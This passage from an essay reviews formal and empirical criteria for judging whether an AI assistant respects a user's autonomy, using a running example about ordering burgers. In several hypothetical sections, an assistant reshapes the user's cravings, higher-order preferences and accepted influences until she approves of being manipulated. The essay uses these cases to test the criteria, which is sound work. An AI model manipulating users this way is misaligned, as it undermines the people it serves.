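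More often the facts concern people. To find out whether widespread theft would make shops lock up their watches, Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. Hooker goes further in a paper in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024). He uses logic to derive, from each rule that a machine follows, a proposition that must be true if the rule is ethical, and machine learning to find out whether it is true. On this approach, studies of people supply facts for the formula but don't determine whether it is right. Hooker and Kim hope that researchers will eventually build a simulated world in which every agent has precisely defined plans, so that a computer could do the whole assessment, but Alice's plans are unlikely to be so well defined.

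The formula also relies on a notion of interference that Hooker and Kim do not analyse, because they think it is clear enough in practice. It is not clear in the case of the assistant that strengthens Alice's craving. If her plan is to order a burger whenever she craves one, nothing hinders that plan, and the assistant has only made her crave burgers more often. Hooker and Kim do count suppressing someone's rational faculties as a violation, but a craving need not suppress them. The assistant may have defeated her older plan to eat healthily, if she still has that plan.

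Under the formula, ordinary competition can also violate autonomy. Two strangers on a bus each plan to take a seat if one is free, and only one is. Both sets of reasons apply, but the strangers cannot both sit down, so each violates the other's autonomy once they have noticed each other. Hooker and Kim could reply that considerate people plan to sit only if nobody else gets there first. That is sensible, but it relies on a convention about who is entitled to the seat, which the formula does not supply.

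Hooker and Kim's medical example shows how hard it is to validate such a formula. A patient declines to take a pill at the prescribed time, and a machine must decide whether to tell a supervisor. The pill would only make the patient a little more comfortable. The Andersons, following two biomedical ethicists, assume that telling would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree. They grant that the patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but they argue that a preference is not a plan and that telling does not stop the patient from doing anything. They take this disagreement as evidence that intuitions are unreliable. Someone who thinks that informing on patients against their wishes is plainly disrespectful could just as well take it as evidence that the formula leaves something out.

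### Gewirth's argument and its computer-checked proof

The philosopher Alan Gewirth made a more ambitious argument in 1978. He claimed that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of self-contradiction, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, at least by my own standards.
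3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has it.

Gewirth's argument is attractive as a foundation because no step depends on what the agent wants. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using it to restrain machines more intelligent than people. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals, because mathematicians have proved this impossible. Kornai hoped that a formal proof of Gewirth's principle could constrain machines in the same way.

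The comparison with squaring the circle is weaker than it looks, because squaring the circle is impossible, whereas a machine may succeed in violating someone's freedom and merely be inconsistent. Kornai grants that the pain of self-contradiction is mild and that people live with it all the time. He also worries that a machine might not recognise humans as agents, much as people have dismissed goldfish as automata.

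He called for a formal proof, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller produced one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018). They wrote the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Their first version proved that every agent must claim the right for itself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which every agent must accept that all agents have it. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), also by Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

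The check shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote them. A second program found a situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the axioms hold, so the axioms do not contradict each other. Philosophers usually cannot show both of these things about a long argument. Neither result shows that the axioms are true, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not trying to defend Gewirth.

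The most useful result may be the premises they had to add. One is that if something is possible and is good for an agent almost by definition, it ought to be brought about. Another is that if something ought to be so, it ought to be achievable. Both are used between steps 4 and 5, where the agent moves from needing something to having a right to it. Anyone who doubts that move can now say which premise they reject.

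A third addition is that being an agent is an essential property, so anyone who is an agent from her own point of view is also an agent from everyone else's. This assumes away Kornai's worry that a machine might not recognise humans as agents.

The axiom about interference treats "somebody interferes with this" as equivalent to "this cannot now come about". Read literally, it implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for Alice to be well, somebody has interfered with her.

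The proof leaves "freedom and well-being" undefined. Its axioms require only that an agent needs it for every purpose, that every agent could have it, and that every agent could lack it. The same proof would therefore hold for a supply of oxygen. It cannot establish whether refusing to order a burger infringes Alice's freedom, or whether ordering it damages her well-being enough to matter.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, draw on the computer-checked proof and describe much of their programme as a research plan. The first hard problem they list is the "cheesecake problem", in which someone wants to eat the cake but knows that she shouldn't. They do not claim to solve it, and ask only that a safe system be able to reason about it and explain its thinking. Alice's assistant would get no further than noting that her freedom seems to favour ordering, while her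 well-being seems to favour refusing.

### Why rights can conflict with what everyone prefers

The economist Amartya Sen found a limit on protecting personal choices in 1970, using nothing but logic. In his example, two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd, have one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought amuses him, and would rather read it himself than see it wasted. From best to worst, their rankings are:

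- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Suppose each of them has the final say over his own reading. Prude chooses whether he or nobody reads the book, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Lewd chooses whether he or nobody reads it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". Suppose also that one outcome beats another whenever both people prefer it. Both would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so "Prude" beats "Lewd". Every outcome loses to another, so no choice respects both people's rights and their shared preference.

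The problem extends beyond the example of the novel. Suppose one person has the right to decide between outcomes w and x, and another between y and z. The first ranks the four outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. Then w beats x by the first person's right, and y beats z by the second's. Both people prefer x to y and z to w, so x beats y and z beats w. Every outcome is beaten by another, which again leaves no winner. If both people have the right to decide between the same two outcomes, their rights conflict whenever they disagree. Therefore, no rule can give even two people one protected choice each, follow every unanimous preference, and still pick an outcome for every set of preferences.

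No survey could overturn this theorem, but people's preferences determine whether the conflict it describes arises in a particular household. If Prude didn't care what Lewd read, there would be no conflict.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights should first rule out some outcomes, and that preferences should then be used to rank only the rest, instead of being weighed against rights in the same ranking. Prude uses his right to rule out reading the book himself, and Lewd uses his to rule out leaving it unread. Lewd therefore reads it, although both would have preferred that Prude read it. This approach fits the idea of respect as a limit, and it means accepting that respect sometimes leaves everyone less satisfied.

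Prude and Lewd might instead agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Both prefer this to the outcome their rights produce. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so somebody may have to hold him to his promise. An assistant that did so would be in the same position as one that holds Alice to her instruction.

### Lines around a person

A criterion could also be based on a boundary around each person that others must not cross. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tries to define this boundary statistically. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he describes the boundary of a living thing as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the state of the blanket is known, the outside provides no further information about the inside. The blanket is directed because it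 has passive parts, such as Alice's eyes and ears, through which the world affects her, and active parts, such as her hands and voice, through which she affects the world.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a later explanation of the idea, starts with a person who influences herself from one moment to the next and surroundings that do the same. The boundary lies between the two. No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how much leaks through it. For one step in time, the inward leak is

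I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where V is the person's inside, A and P are the active and passive parts of her boundary, E is her surroundings, and the dashes mark the next moment. I is mutual information, as in the definition of empowerment. The leak is whatever her surroundings reveal about her next state and actions that her present state and boundary do not. A similar quantity measures the outward leak, which a device that read her thoughts would increase.

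Suppose the assistant tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, makes Alice crave a burger through an implant in her brain. The craving can be predicted from the coin but not from anything on her boundary, so one bit of information leaks in. Now suppose that on heads the assistant instead shows her a picture of a burger, which reliably produces the same craving. The picture reaches her through her eyes, which are part of her boundary, so the leak is zero. The measure has to work roughly like this, or every conversation would count as an intrusion. But a rule against leaks would then forbid the implant and still let the assistant influence Alice through her senses, for example by sending her messages praising burgers for a month.

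The leak also depends on the probability of each course of events in the model. If the assistant could rewire Alice's brain at any moment but has zero probability of doing so in the model, the leak is zero. Researchers could instead ask what would happen if the assistant tried, which requires a model of cause and effect as well as probabilities.

Someone must also decide where the line goes. If the variables describe fixed regions of space, a blanket around Alice in her armchair will enclose only the armchair once she gets up. Her diary, her bank account and her bedroom are outside her skin, yet reading the diary without permission seems more disrespectful than brushing against her arm on a bus. Statistics might show that she writes in the diary every night, but to learn that it is private, one has to know what she and the people around her treat as hers.

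### Acting only with consent

A surgeon who cuts through Alice's skin does her no wrong if she agreed to the operation. According to Hooker and Kim, this is because consent changes a person's plan. If someone plans to travel next month and then agrees to surgery, her plan becomes to travel if there are no complications. If complications keep her at home, the surgeon has not interfered with that plan. Likewise, a hospital may withdraw privileges from patients who skip their pills if the patients agreed to this on admission. Hooker and Kim add that staff should discuss the terms with patients instead of handing them a stack of forms, and that patients need a realistic alternative to agreeing. Both requirements are harder to meet when one party is far more powerful than the other.

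AI safety researchers have also considered making consent the basis of everything a robot does. Such a robot would act only when it was confident that its owner wanted it to and understood the consequences. It would not steer her towards a decision it thought best for her, or pry into her private life to learn how to help, unless she had agreed to that too.

A robot could not wait for explicit consent to everything, because its owner would have to approve every movement of its arm. If she takes cream in her coffee, the robot should be able to add it without asking. It must therefore infer consent, even when she has said yes, since people sometimes say yes under duress. She also cannot understand every consequence of what she consents to. The robot's trip to buy bananas will slightly alter the weather and might eventually change which city a hurricane hits. She can consent to the trip without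 knowing this, but not if the robot chose its route to cause the hurricane. The robot needs a way to distinguish the consequences she must understand from those she can ignore.

Suppose a robot acts only if it is at least 95% sure that its owner, Alice, both wants the action and understands it. If it is 99% sure that she wants a dish but only 80% sure that she knows the dish contains peanuts, it must ask or explain first. The 95% threshold does not follow from logic, and a designer might reasonably demand more certainty for surgery than for coffee. The robot has to estimate the other two figures from what Alice says and does, and people are not always consistent.

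The rule needs supplementing for people who cannot give informed consent, since otherwise a robot could not change a baby's nappy. It also needs a threshold for how much an action must affect someone before their consent is required. If everyone whom an action might affect had a veto, the robot could do very little.

Alice seems to have clearly consented to being refused when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests. On Hooker and Kim's account, any coherent plan of hers to order through the assistant must then include the condition that she hasn't told it to refuse, so a refusal would not interfere with her plan. But tonight she asked it to disregard that instruction. If this withdraws her consent, the condition is met and a refusal does interfere. The formula can represent whether she has consented but has no rule for when consent lapses.

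A designer could set a rule that Alice's latest word always counts, or that a withdrawal takes effect only after a day. The first rule would reward an assistant that wore her down until she gave in. The second might hold her to a plan she had sincerely given up. The designer needs an account of which wishes are Alice's own to choose between the two rules.

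## The view that a criterion must rest on preferences the person endorses

Whether the assistant should follow Alice's latest request seems to depend on whether she endorses it. If she has reconsidered her diet plan and given it up, the assistant should order the burger. If the assistant has worn her down, she may be asking for something she would rather not want. Her menu, her boundary and the record of what she agreed to can be the same in both cases. People who hold the third view therefore conclude that a formula that leaves out her attitude to her own preferences does not measure autonomy.

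They make a similar point about options. If everyone knew for certain that Jill, the graduate, would choose civil engineering, it is hard to see what she would gain from also being able to teach. Foster answers that Jill may be undecided, and that the chance to teach is worth something to her now if she might come to prefer it. On this account, options matter because of what people might want, so a measure of options has to include some view of those possible preferences.

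This view also distinguishes between kinds of influence. A friend who talks Alice into taking up cooking changes what she wants, and so does an app that badgers her until she gives in. Neither removes any of her options or directly alters her brain. On this view, they differ because Alice is glad to have become someone who cooks, or at least glad to have friends who argue with her, but she is glad neither of the change the app made nor of having an app that badgers her.

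### One preference, several or all of them

Foster's framework starts from a list of the preferences Alice might have when she chooses. The list can contain one preference, several, or every possible one. A menu covers a dish if, for every preference on the list, something on the menu is at least as good as the dish by that preference. Foster scores a menu by the number of dishes it covers.

Suppose salad, soup and burgers are the only dishes in the world. The table gives the scores for three lists.

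| Menu | Only possible order: salad, soup, burger | That order or its reverse | Every order possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Soup | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Burger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salad, soup | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Soup, burger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Salad, burger | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With one known preference, only the best dish on the menu matters, so salad alone scores as high as all three dishes together. With two opposite preferences, variety also matters. Salad and soup score lower than all three dishes, because neither is as good as the burger on a night when Alice craves one. Adding soup to salad and burger gains her nothing, because one of the other two is always better.

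If every order of preference is possible, each dish comes first in some order. A menu therefore cannot cover a dish that is not on it, and its score is the number of dishes it contains. Pattanaik and Xu derived the same ranking from their axioms without mentioning preferences.

The economist Kenneth Arrow reached the same result by a different method, which Foster also describes. Arrow gives each possible preference a probability and scores a menu by the average value of its best option. If a dish is worth 3 points when it comes first, 2 when it comes second and 1 when it comes last, and all six orders are equally likely, then any single dish averages 2 points, any pair about 2.67, and the full menu 3, so menus again rank by size. An analyst who uses this ranking in effect assumes that the meal that would put Alice in hospital is as likely to be her favourite as the salad. Foster calls such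 assumptions unrealistic.

Defenders of counting can deny that they assume anything about which preferences are likely. *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008) explains that liberal theorists have generally held that whether someone wants to do a thing is irrelevant to whether she is free to do it. Someone who counts options for this reason may reach the same ranking as someone who starts from assumptions about preferences, without sharing those assumptions. This is a good defence of counting as a measure of freedom, but a poor one of counting as a measure of autonomy, which concerns a person's own values. To measure autonomy by counting, the analyst needs a reason to ignore what Alice might want, and the equivalence between the two rankings shows how strange her possible wants would have to be for the count to reflect them.

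The scores also depend on when Alice finds out what she wants. Foster gives an example from Sen about choosing films, adapted here to dinner. In one mood, Alice values salad at 5, soup at 0 and a burger at −3. In the other, she values them at −5, 0 and 3. If she orders once she knows her mood, she never picks soup. If she has to order at noon without knowing, and wants to avoid the worst outcome, she picks soup, because it is worth 0 in either mood and the other dishes could be worth less. An assistant that dropped soup from the menu would therefore take away her preferred choice only if she had to order before knowing her mood.

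### Which preferences to admit

Most analysts want a list somewhere between one preference and all of them. In *Evaluating choice* (1982), the political theorist Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden proposed admitting the preferences that a reasonable person could have. Cote explains in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021) that the analyst sets aside everything known about the person's own tastes and considers what anyone in her situation might intelligibly prefer. An option counts if at least one such preference ranks it above the alternatives. The reasonableness requirement excludes very few preferences, such as a general wish to avoid pain more on Tuesdays than on Wednesdays.

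A measure based on what a reasonable person might prefer has an advantage over asking Alice, because an assistant cannot change it by influencing her cravings. But like a count of options, the measure does not fall when the assistant manipulates her.

*On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) ranks menus of options using reasonable preferences. In Cote's account, a menu's score is the number of options that come first under at least one reasonable preference. Suppose someone can buy insurance or skip it, and reasonable people differ about which is better. The score is 2. If an insurer then offers her the same policy free, every reasonable person would prefer the free policy, so the score falls to 1. Cote rightly objects that a valuable new opportunity does not make people less free when the old ones remain.

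Repairing the rule is harder than it looks. The insurance example comes from Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, who uses it to show that five plausible principles contradict each other:

- Being able to buy or skip gives better freedom of choice than having to buy.
- Adding options that are clearly worse than one already available does not improve it.
- Adding options never makes it worse.
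- Two situations with only one option each are equal in this respect.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Suppose the menu contains only the free policy. Adding "buy" and "skip" adds only worse options, so {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}. But {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which has fewer options, and {buy, skip} is better than {buy}. Therefore {free} is better than {buy}. Yet {free} and {buy} each leave the person no choice, so they should be equal.

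Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. Anyone who disagrees must give up a principle, and each measure described so far violates a different one. Counting rewards adding clearly worse options, Pattanaik and Xu's later rule sometimes penalises adding a better one, and Foster's score ranks a person forced to take the free policy above a person forced to pay. Jones and Sugden, who proved a similar theorem, attribute the problem to an ambiguity: one can value a menu because it could satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it calls for a significant act of choice. The distinction matters for Alice's assistant because it could find her a dinner so good that she has nothing left to decide.

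Bavetta and Peragine object to reasonableness as the test. In *Measuring autonomy freedom* (2006), they tie the admissible preferences to the decision maker's awareness of the opportunities available. They compare pairs of a menu and a set of preferences by counting the options that come first under at least one preference in the set. The same menu can therefore offer different people different amounts of autonomy. Suppose Alice's set contains one preference that puts the burger first and another that puts the salad first, so a menu with all three dishes scores 2. If the assistant never mentions salad and the preference for it drops out of her set, the score falls to 1, although all three dishes can still be delivered. Counting the dishes on the menu would miss this loss. But because the formula counts first choices, it still has the fault that the free insurance exposed.

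Analysts also have to find out what people are aware of. In *The Economics of Freedom*, Bavetta and Navarra built a measure of autonomy freedom from people's answers to the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in many countries. The theory in this line of work came from axioms.

Constanze Binder, a philosopher, derives the admissible preferences from the person's own values instead. Costella (2023) describes the method in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*. If salad is at least as good as soup by every one of Alice's values, any admissible preference must rank it at least as high. Where her values conflict, as when her health favours salad and her love of Friday nights with friends favours a burger, either order is admissible. This method is closer to autonomy than relying on a stranger's view of what is reasonable. But Costella points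 out that Alice may not know how every option ranks by each of her values, and that outsiders would find this even harder to learn.

### Three ways to write endorsement

None of these lists shows whether Alice endorses the preference she has tonight. To represent that, a model must also include her attitude to her preferences. As before, let R₁ be what she wanted when she gave the instruction and R₂ what she wants now.

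The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen both suggested in the 1970s that people can rank their own preferences as well as their options. Write

R₁ ≻ₜ R₂

if, at time t, Alice would rather have the preferences R₁ than R₂. She endorses a preference at that time if there is no alternative she would rather have. This is Frankfurt's idea in symbols. If she craves a burger but wishes she didn't, R₁ ≻ R₂ and the craving fails.

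This ranking test needs a list of alternatives. If the list includes every possible preference, almost nobody endorses the preferences they have. Alice, for example, would probably rather love plain lentils. The test also needs a measure of how strong each preference is. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) warns that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Alice mildly wishes she liked burgers less but wants one very much, the analyst has to weigh the two, so the formula again needs a number like w.

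Christman's account gives a history test. Let h be the way Alice came to have a preference R, and c the conditions under which she thinks about it. She accepts R if

Accept(R, h, c) = 1,

which means that, on learning h and reflecting under c, she would not reject R. The term h is what separates Alice's bakery craving from one that the assistant's messages produced.

Much depends on the choice of c. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields define idealised preferences as those a person would have with rational reflection, full information, no pressure and plenty of time. They argue that these requirements are preferences about preferences, which a person need not share. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Alice may trust what she wants at a noisy table with friends more than what she would want alone with her blood-pressure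 chart. An analyst who includes the chart in c has partly decided for her which of these preferences counts.

Franklin and colleagues also describe preferences about how preferences change, which they think matter even when a person is happy with the preference she ends up with. Their account is in words, but one way to put it in symbols is to let Mₜ be the set of methods of influence that Alice accepts at time t. A change from R₁ to R₂ passes the method test if every method that produced it belongs to Mₜ, where t is a time before the influence began. Alice might accept honest information and a daily reminder, but not flattery or messages timed for when she is tired. In the version of her story where the assistant soothes her worries until she is content to eat badly, the change fails unless she had accepted this kind of soothing beforehand, even if she is pleased afterwards. The same change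 passes the ranking test if the analyst applies it at the end, because by then she ranks R₂ above R₁.

The history test and the method test can also give different results. Suppose Alice hates teasing and would have refused it, but her sister teases her into running. A year later, knowing exactly how it happened, she is delighted to be a runner. Her love of running passes the history test but fails the method test. If she instead agrees to hypnosis to curb her cravings, then later hears a recording of the sessions and rejects the result, the change passes the method test but fails the history test. A designer who thinks respect means asking first will prefer the method test, though many influences that people are later grateful for would fail it.

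An analyst can write all three tests without collecting data, but applying them requires facts about Alice. The set M is the easiest of these inputs to obtain, since an assistant could ask her about it during setup. That would be ordinary use of the product, not a study of whether it works. Her answers might still be poorly informed, since she may approve of reminders without imagining that she could get forty a day.

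### The regress of higher orders

Alice's wish not to crave burgers may be no more her own than the craving. If a preference becomes her own only when a higher preference endorses it, that higher preference needs endorsement too, and so on without end. In the ranking test, ≻ would need a ranking of rankings above it, which would need a further ranking above that.

People do have a few preferences of the third order or higher. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire for one's ethical views to be consistent is a third-order preference, because it concerns how to resolve conflicts between first-order and second-order preferences. But nobody has preferences at every order, so nobody could pass a test that required them.

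One reply is that the analyst can stop once considering higher-order preferences changes nothing. If Alice wants to resist her cravings, is glad that she wants this, and would be glad of that too if asked, the analyst has no reason to continue. Frankfurt similarly held that once a person commits decisively to a desire, no question about higher orders remains. Stopping there works for people whose preferences agree at every level, but not for someone who wishes she could resist burgers and also wishes she were less preoccupied with resisting them, as many dieters probably do. Even when a person's preferences agree at every level, the analyst can't tell from this what produced the agreement.

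Christman's conditions on reflection end the regress differently, because none of them is a further preference. But somebody other than Alice has set this standard, so a criterion that includes it no longer rests on endorsement alone. Including it still seems worthwhile, because without some outside standard, any sufficiently thorough conditioning would pass.

### A person manipulated at every level

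Suppose that over a year the assistant changes what Alice wants, what she wants to want, and which methods of influence she accepts. At the end, she ranks her new preferences first and approves of everything the assistant did. If it has also left her unconcerned about where her desires come from, she will read the full record of the year without objecting. Her new preferences also pass the history test, unless the analyst can show that the assistant inhibited her reflection or left it less than minimally rational.

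The simple formula with w had the same weakness, except that here the assistant changes Alice's attitude to the craving instead of the craving itself. Her attitude is harder to change, but the influence may still have altered anything that a criterion takes from her afterwards.

The method test uses Alice's answers from before the influence began to remove this opportunity. But fixing her answers in advance would also hold her to views she has outgrown. She might have refused all advice about money at twenty but want it badly at forty.

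A designer could let the person revise the set M only through methods already in M. She could then change her mind after honest argument but not after flattery. This rule is attractive, but a series of small steps can defeat it. Someone who accepts one reminder a day may accept two after a few weeks, and in time she may accept being badgered, although each step satisfied the rule. Her approvals also cannot go back to the beginning, because her parents shaped her before she had any view about being shaped.

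Another reply is to use an inaction baseline, which considers what Alice would accept if the assistant had never been switched on. That version of Alice exists only in a model, and other influences would have shaped her. If a burger chain's advertising would have given her the same craving and the same contentment with it, an assistant that produced both first would pass. Removing the advertising from the baseline would seem fairer, but the analyst would then have to decide which other influences to keep, such as her sister's, her doctor's, or her school's.

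### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People can come to want less without anyone trying to change their minds. Costella gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans the universities that teach medicine, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

A simple rule might count only the options Bob considers best. By his original preferences, he had one such option before the ban and has none after it, but by his new preferences, which rank farming best, he had one before and still has one. Under this rule, he regains his freedom by getting used to the ban. The same rule would let an assistant block every burger restaurant and wait for Alice to stop minding.

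Replacing Bob's preferences with reasonable ones avoids this result but requires deciding what is reasonable. Costella defends a way to keep Bob's own preferences, arguing that an unchosen option has value for self-expression because a person shows what matters to her by turning it down. On this account, an alternative adds such value if the person can compare it with her best option, she is not indifferent between the two, and it is not worse in every respect she cares about.

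Being a doctor still meets these conditions after Bob adapts. He now ranks it below farming, but it remains better in some respect he cares about, such as healing people. So he had two valuable options before the ban and has one after it, whether the analyst uses his old preferences or his new ones. Likewise, if Alice still finds burgers cheaper and tastier, blocking them removes a valuable option even after she has come to prefer salad. To apply the test, the analyst needs to know her overall ranking and whether all her concerns favour salad over the burger, which is much less than a complete account of her values.

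The argument assumes that after adapting, Bob still ranks the jobs as he did before on each individual concern, even if he weighs the concerns differently. Costella surveys several philosophical accounts of adaptation and finds that this holds in all of them. But adaptation can also change the rankings themselves. In Costella's example, a conservative society has shaped all of a woman's concerns, so that she judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect. Banning miniskirts then takes away nothing that has self-expressive value for her. Costella treats such "higher-order adaptation" as a separate problem that the proposal does not solve. The distinction is fair, but it leaves out some of the people whom critics of adapted preferences most want to protect. Counting would register the ban as a loss, because it ignores the woman's opinion of miniskirts along with all her other opinions.

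A criterion may be wrong to discount what she wants. The philosopher Serene Khader, whom Costella cites, argues that forming preferences to fit one's circumstances is best understood as an autonomous process. An official who told the woman that her taste in dresses was not really hers would show her less respect than most of her neighbours do. One can object to the ban without disputing her taste, for instance because the ban restricts other women or because she might change her mind. But anyone who applies a criterion that discounts adapted preferences will sometimes overrule the people it was supposed to protect, and accepting those preferences will sometimes mean approving of the conditions that deprived them.

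### What a criterion has to assume

Anyone who builds a criterion on preferences has to decide whose preferences to use, when to consult them, how much reflection to require, and what to compare the result with.

| Decision | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | Anyone's, with every order possible | Gives weight to options that hardly anyone could want |
| | A reasonable person's | Somebody must define "reasonable", and the measure misses manipulation of the actual person |
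| | Those that fit her awareness of her options | Somebody must find out what she is aware of |
| | Her own | Requires facts about her, which a system may be able to change |
| At what time | Before the influence | Can hold her to views she has sincerely given up, and offers no starting point for judging her upbringing |
| | After the influence | Lets a system produce the approval that it needs |
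| Under what reflection | None beyond what she has done | Can accept a whim or a conditioned desire as her own |
| | Informed, calm and unhurried | Describes a person nobody can observe, by a standard she may not share |
| Against what baseline | Her life without the system | Excuses a system for harm that others would have done anyway |
| | Her life before the system | Blames or credits the system for changes that would have happened without it |
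| | Her life without any improper influence | Requires a prior account of which influences are improper |

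## The view that only studies with people can show whether autonomy is respected

Every criterion based on endorsement requires facts about people. To apply one to Alice, researchers have to find out what she is aware of, which methods of influence she accepts, and whether she would reject a craving if she learned where it came from. People who hold the fourth view conclude that researchers should study people directly, and that a formula nobody has tested on people shows little about whether a system respects their autonomy.

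One of their arguments is that autonomy is partly psychological. Suppose the assistant reminds Alice of her diet plan by writing either "it's up to you" or "you promised". Either way, she has the same restaurants to choose from and the same information, and she may order the same dinner. But the second message might make her feel pushed, which a measure of her options cannot detect.

Human psychology also has quirks that no axiom predicts. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which a machine used electricity to move people's muscles before they could react to an event. People felt more in control when the machine waited slightly longer, although it still acted before they could. Researchers probably could not have worked out the right delay without testing it on people.

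Finally, a formula's free parameters need values. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size, β measures how reliably people pick the option that serves their goal. With ζ = 2, raising β from 2 to 3 raises the best number of options from about six to about nineteen. Researchers can estimate β by watching people choose, but they can't derive it from the axioms.

This last argument shows only that calibration needs data. To show that validation also needs human studies, defenders of this view must argue that those studies measure autonomy.

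### Asking people whether they feel autonomous

Psychologists have measured people's sense of autonomy for decades. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others). Autonomy here means acting with a sense of volition, in line with one's values, and does not require many options. If Alice gladly follows a strict diet from her doctor, she may score high on autonomy even though she has few dishes to choose from.

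Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, explain how to use the theory's main questionnaire. People rate 24 statements from 1, "not true at all", to 5, "completely true". Eight of the statements concern autonomy, with four about having it and four about being denied it. For example:

- "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want."
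- "I feel my choices express who I really am."
- "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do."
- "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations."

To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4, and average all eight. If Alice averages 4 on the positive statements and 2 on the negative ones, her score is 4. Under the manual, researchers may also score the two halves separately, so the result depends partly on which method they choose. Someone who averages 3 on both halves gets the same combined score as someone who averages 2 on both, though the second person feels both less free and less forced.

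Its developers started with 42 statements and kept the 24 that worked best among 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. In all four countries, students whose needs were satisfied reported more vitality and satisfaction with life, and students whose needs were frustrated reported more symptoms of depression. These links held even for students who said they did not want these needs met, so the results do not seem to depend on wanting independence.

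In *Assessing autonomy, competence, and relatedness briefly*, Martela and Ryan (2024) gave the positive statements to 353 people in the United Kingdom, along with other questionnaires about their lives. The table shows the correlations between the scores, where 1 or −1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Score | Life satisfaction | Meaning in life | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
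| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.75 | −0.43 |
| Competence | 0.57 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.51 |

These are strong correlations for psychology, but people answered all the questions in the same survey, so a good or bad mood could have affected every answer. The autonomy and competence scores also correlated at 0.73, and researchers often take a correlation above 0.70 as a sign that two scales overlap substantially. Autonomy scores correlated about as strongly with meaning in life (0.80) as with a new question that Martela and Ryan wrote to capture autonomy alone (0.81). A single question is a noisy measure, which lowers the second figure. Even so, the scale may be measuring a general sense that life is going well.

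Other designs give better evidence about cause and effect. In an experiment that the manual describes, 289 adolescents read a story in which parents made a request in a controlling, neutral or supportive way. The controlling wording made them feel their autonomy was frustrated, which made them more inclined to resist. This supports the point about "you promised", though the adolescents were only imagining the request. *Autonomy support for the academic goal pursuit and subjective well-being* followed students with disabilities over time. Those with more support for their autonomy from people close to them gained more in well-being, but the support explained only about 3% of the variation in well-being after adjusting for where each student started.

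Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much Is (Meta-Analytically) True*, found 60 meta-analyses, each combining the results of many studies, that tested parts of the theory or its applications. The scales almost certainly predict how well people's lives are going. But well-being and autonomy can diverge, as they may when Alice orders the burger, so predicting well-being does not show that a scale measures autonomy.

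### What studies of technology measure

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, disagree more about what to measure. Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 that discussed people's agency or autonomy, and only 58 of them explicitly defined either term. The reviewers sorted the papers by what they seemed to mean, and many papers fell into more than one group:

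| What autonomy or agency involves | Papers | What it would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the action | 122 | She places the order herself |
| Making the decision | 99 | She decides what to order |
| Getting results that fit one's values | 41 | Her dinner suits her values, whoever chose it |
| Forming one's identity and values | 24 | The assistant affects what she comes to value |

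An assistant that learned Alice's values and ordered suitable dinners without asking her would do badly on the first two standards and well on the third. Two teams using different standards could therefore run faultless experiments on the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions about whether it supports her autonomy.

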